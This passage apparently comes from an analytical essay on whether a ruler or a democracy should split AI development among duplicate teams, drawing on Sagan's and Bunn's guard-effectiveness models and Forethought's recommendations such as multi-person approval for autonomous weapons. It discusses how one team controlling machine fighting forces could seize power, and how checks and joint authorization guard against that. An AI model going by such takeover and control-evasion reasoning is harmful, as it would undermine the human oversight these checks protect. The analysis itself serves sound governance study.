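How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness because they all rely on their colleagues. Six guards are then useless. Bunn changed the example so that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. In his version, the force's effectiveness rises to roughly 90 percent as guards are added, then declines only slowly. He thinks this is more realistic, since many places employ large guard forces, but he concedes that no public data can settle it. A ruler who added AI teams to watch the others would also have to guess at their effect.

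Concentrating AI development also has advantages. Forethought concedes that a single project could spend more on safety than several competing ones, and might be easier to protect from theft. If a dictator uses three suppliers, foreign spies have three sets of engineers, offices and computers to target.

I expect duplicate teams to help a ruler most while people still do the fighting. Engineers can then obstruct him but can hardly seize power, and duplicate teams are the best protection against obstruction. If machines take over the fighting, a single team might be able to seize power without soldiers, so duplicate teams become much more dangerous. Joint authorization is then the better choice, preferably requiring two of three teams to agree so that one team's refusal cannot leave the ruler defenseless.

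### Protecting a ruler or a constitution

Forethought's advice is mainly for democracies and is meant to stop anyone, including the head of state, from seizing power illegally. Forethought recommends that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons need approval from several people, and from more people for a major change of objective. It suggests that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. It also recommends that AI developers share information with legislators from all the major parties.

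A dictator would copy only part of this, because he wants the teams to check each other but not him. He would have them report to him separately, settle their disputes himself and keep the power to override them. All the teams would then depend on him, so anyone who captured him, or could convincingly issue orders in his name, would inherit control over all of them. The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt took a step toward this when they cut Gorbachev's telephone lines.

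The two aims also differ on whether a refusal is a failure. If all three teams must approve an order to fire on protesters and one refuses, the dictator has been obstructed, but a constitution may require exactly that refusal. He would therefore see the 5.9 percent risk of a blockage as a drawback of the unanimous rule, while a legislature might accept that risk to restrain him. Similarly, solidarity between rival engineers weakens a ruler who hopes to play them off against each other, but it could help a democracy if its president gave all of them the same illegal order.
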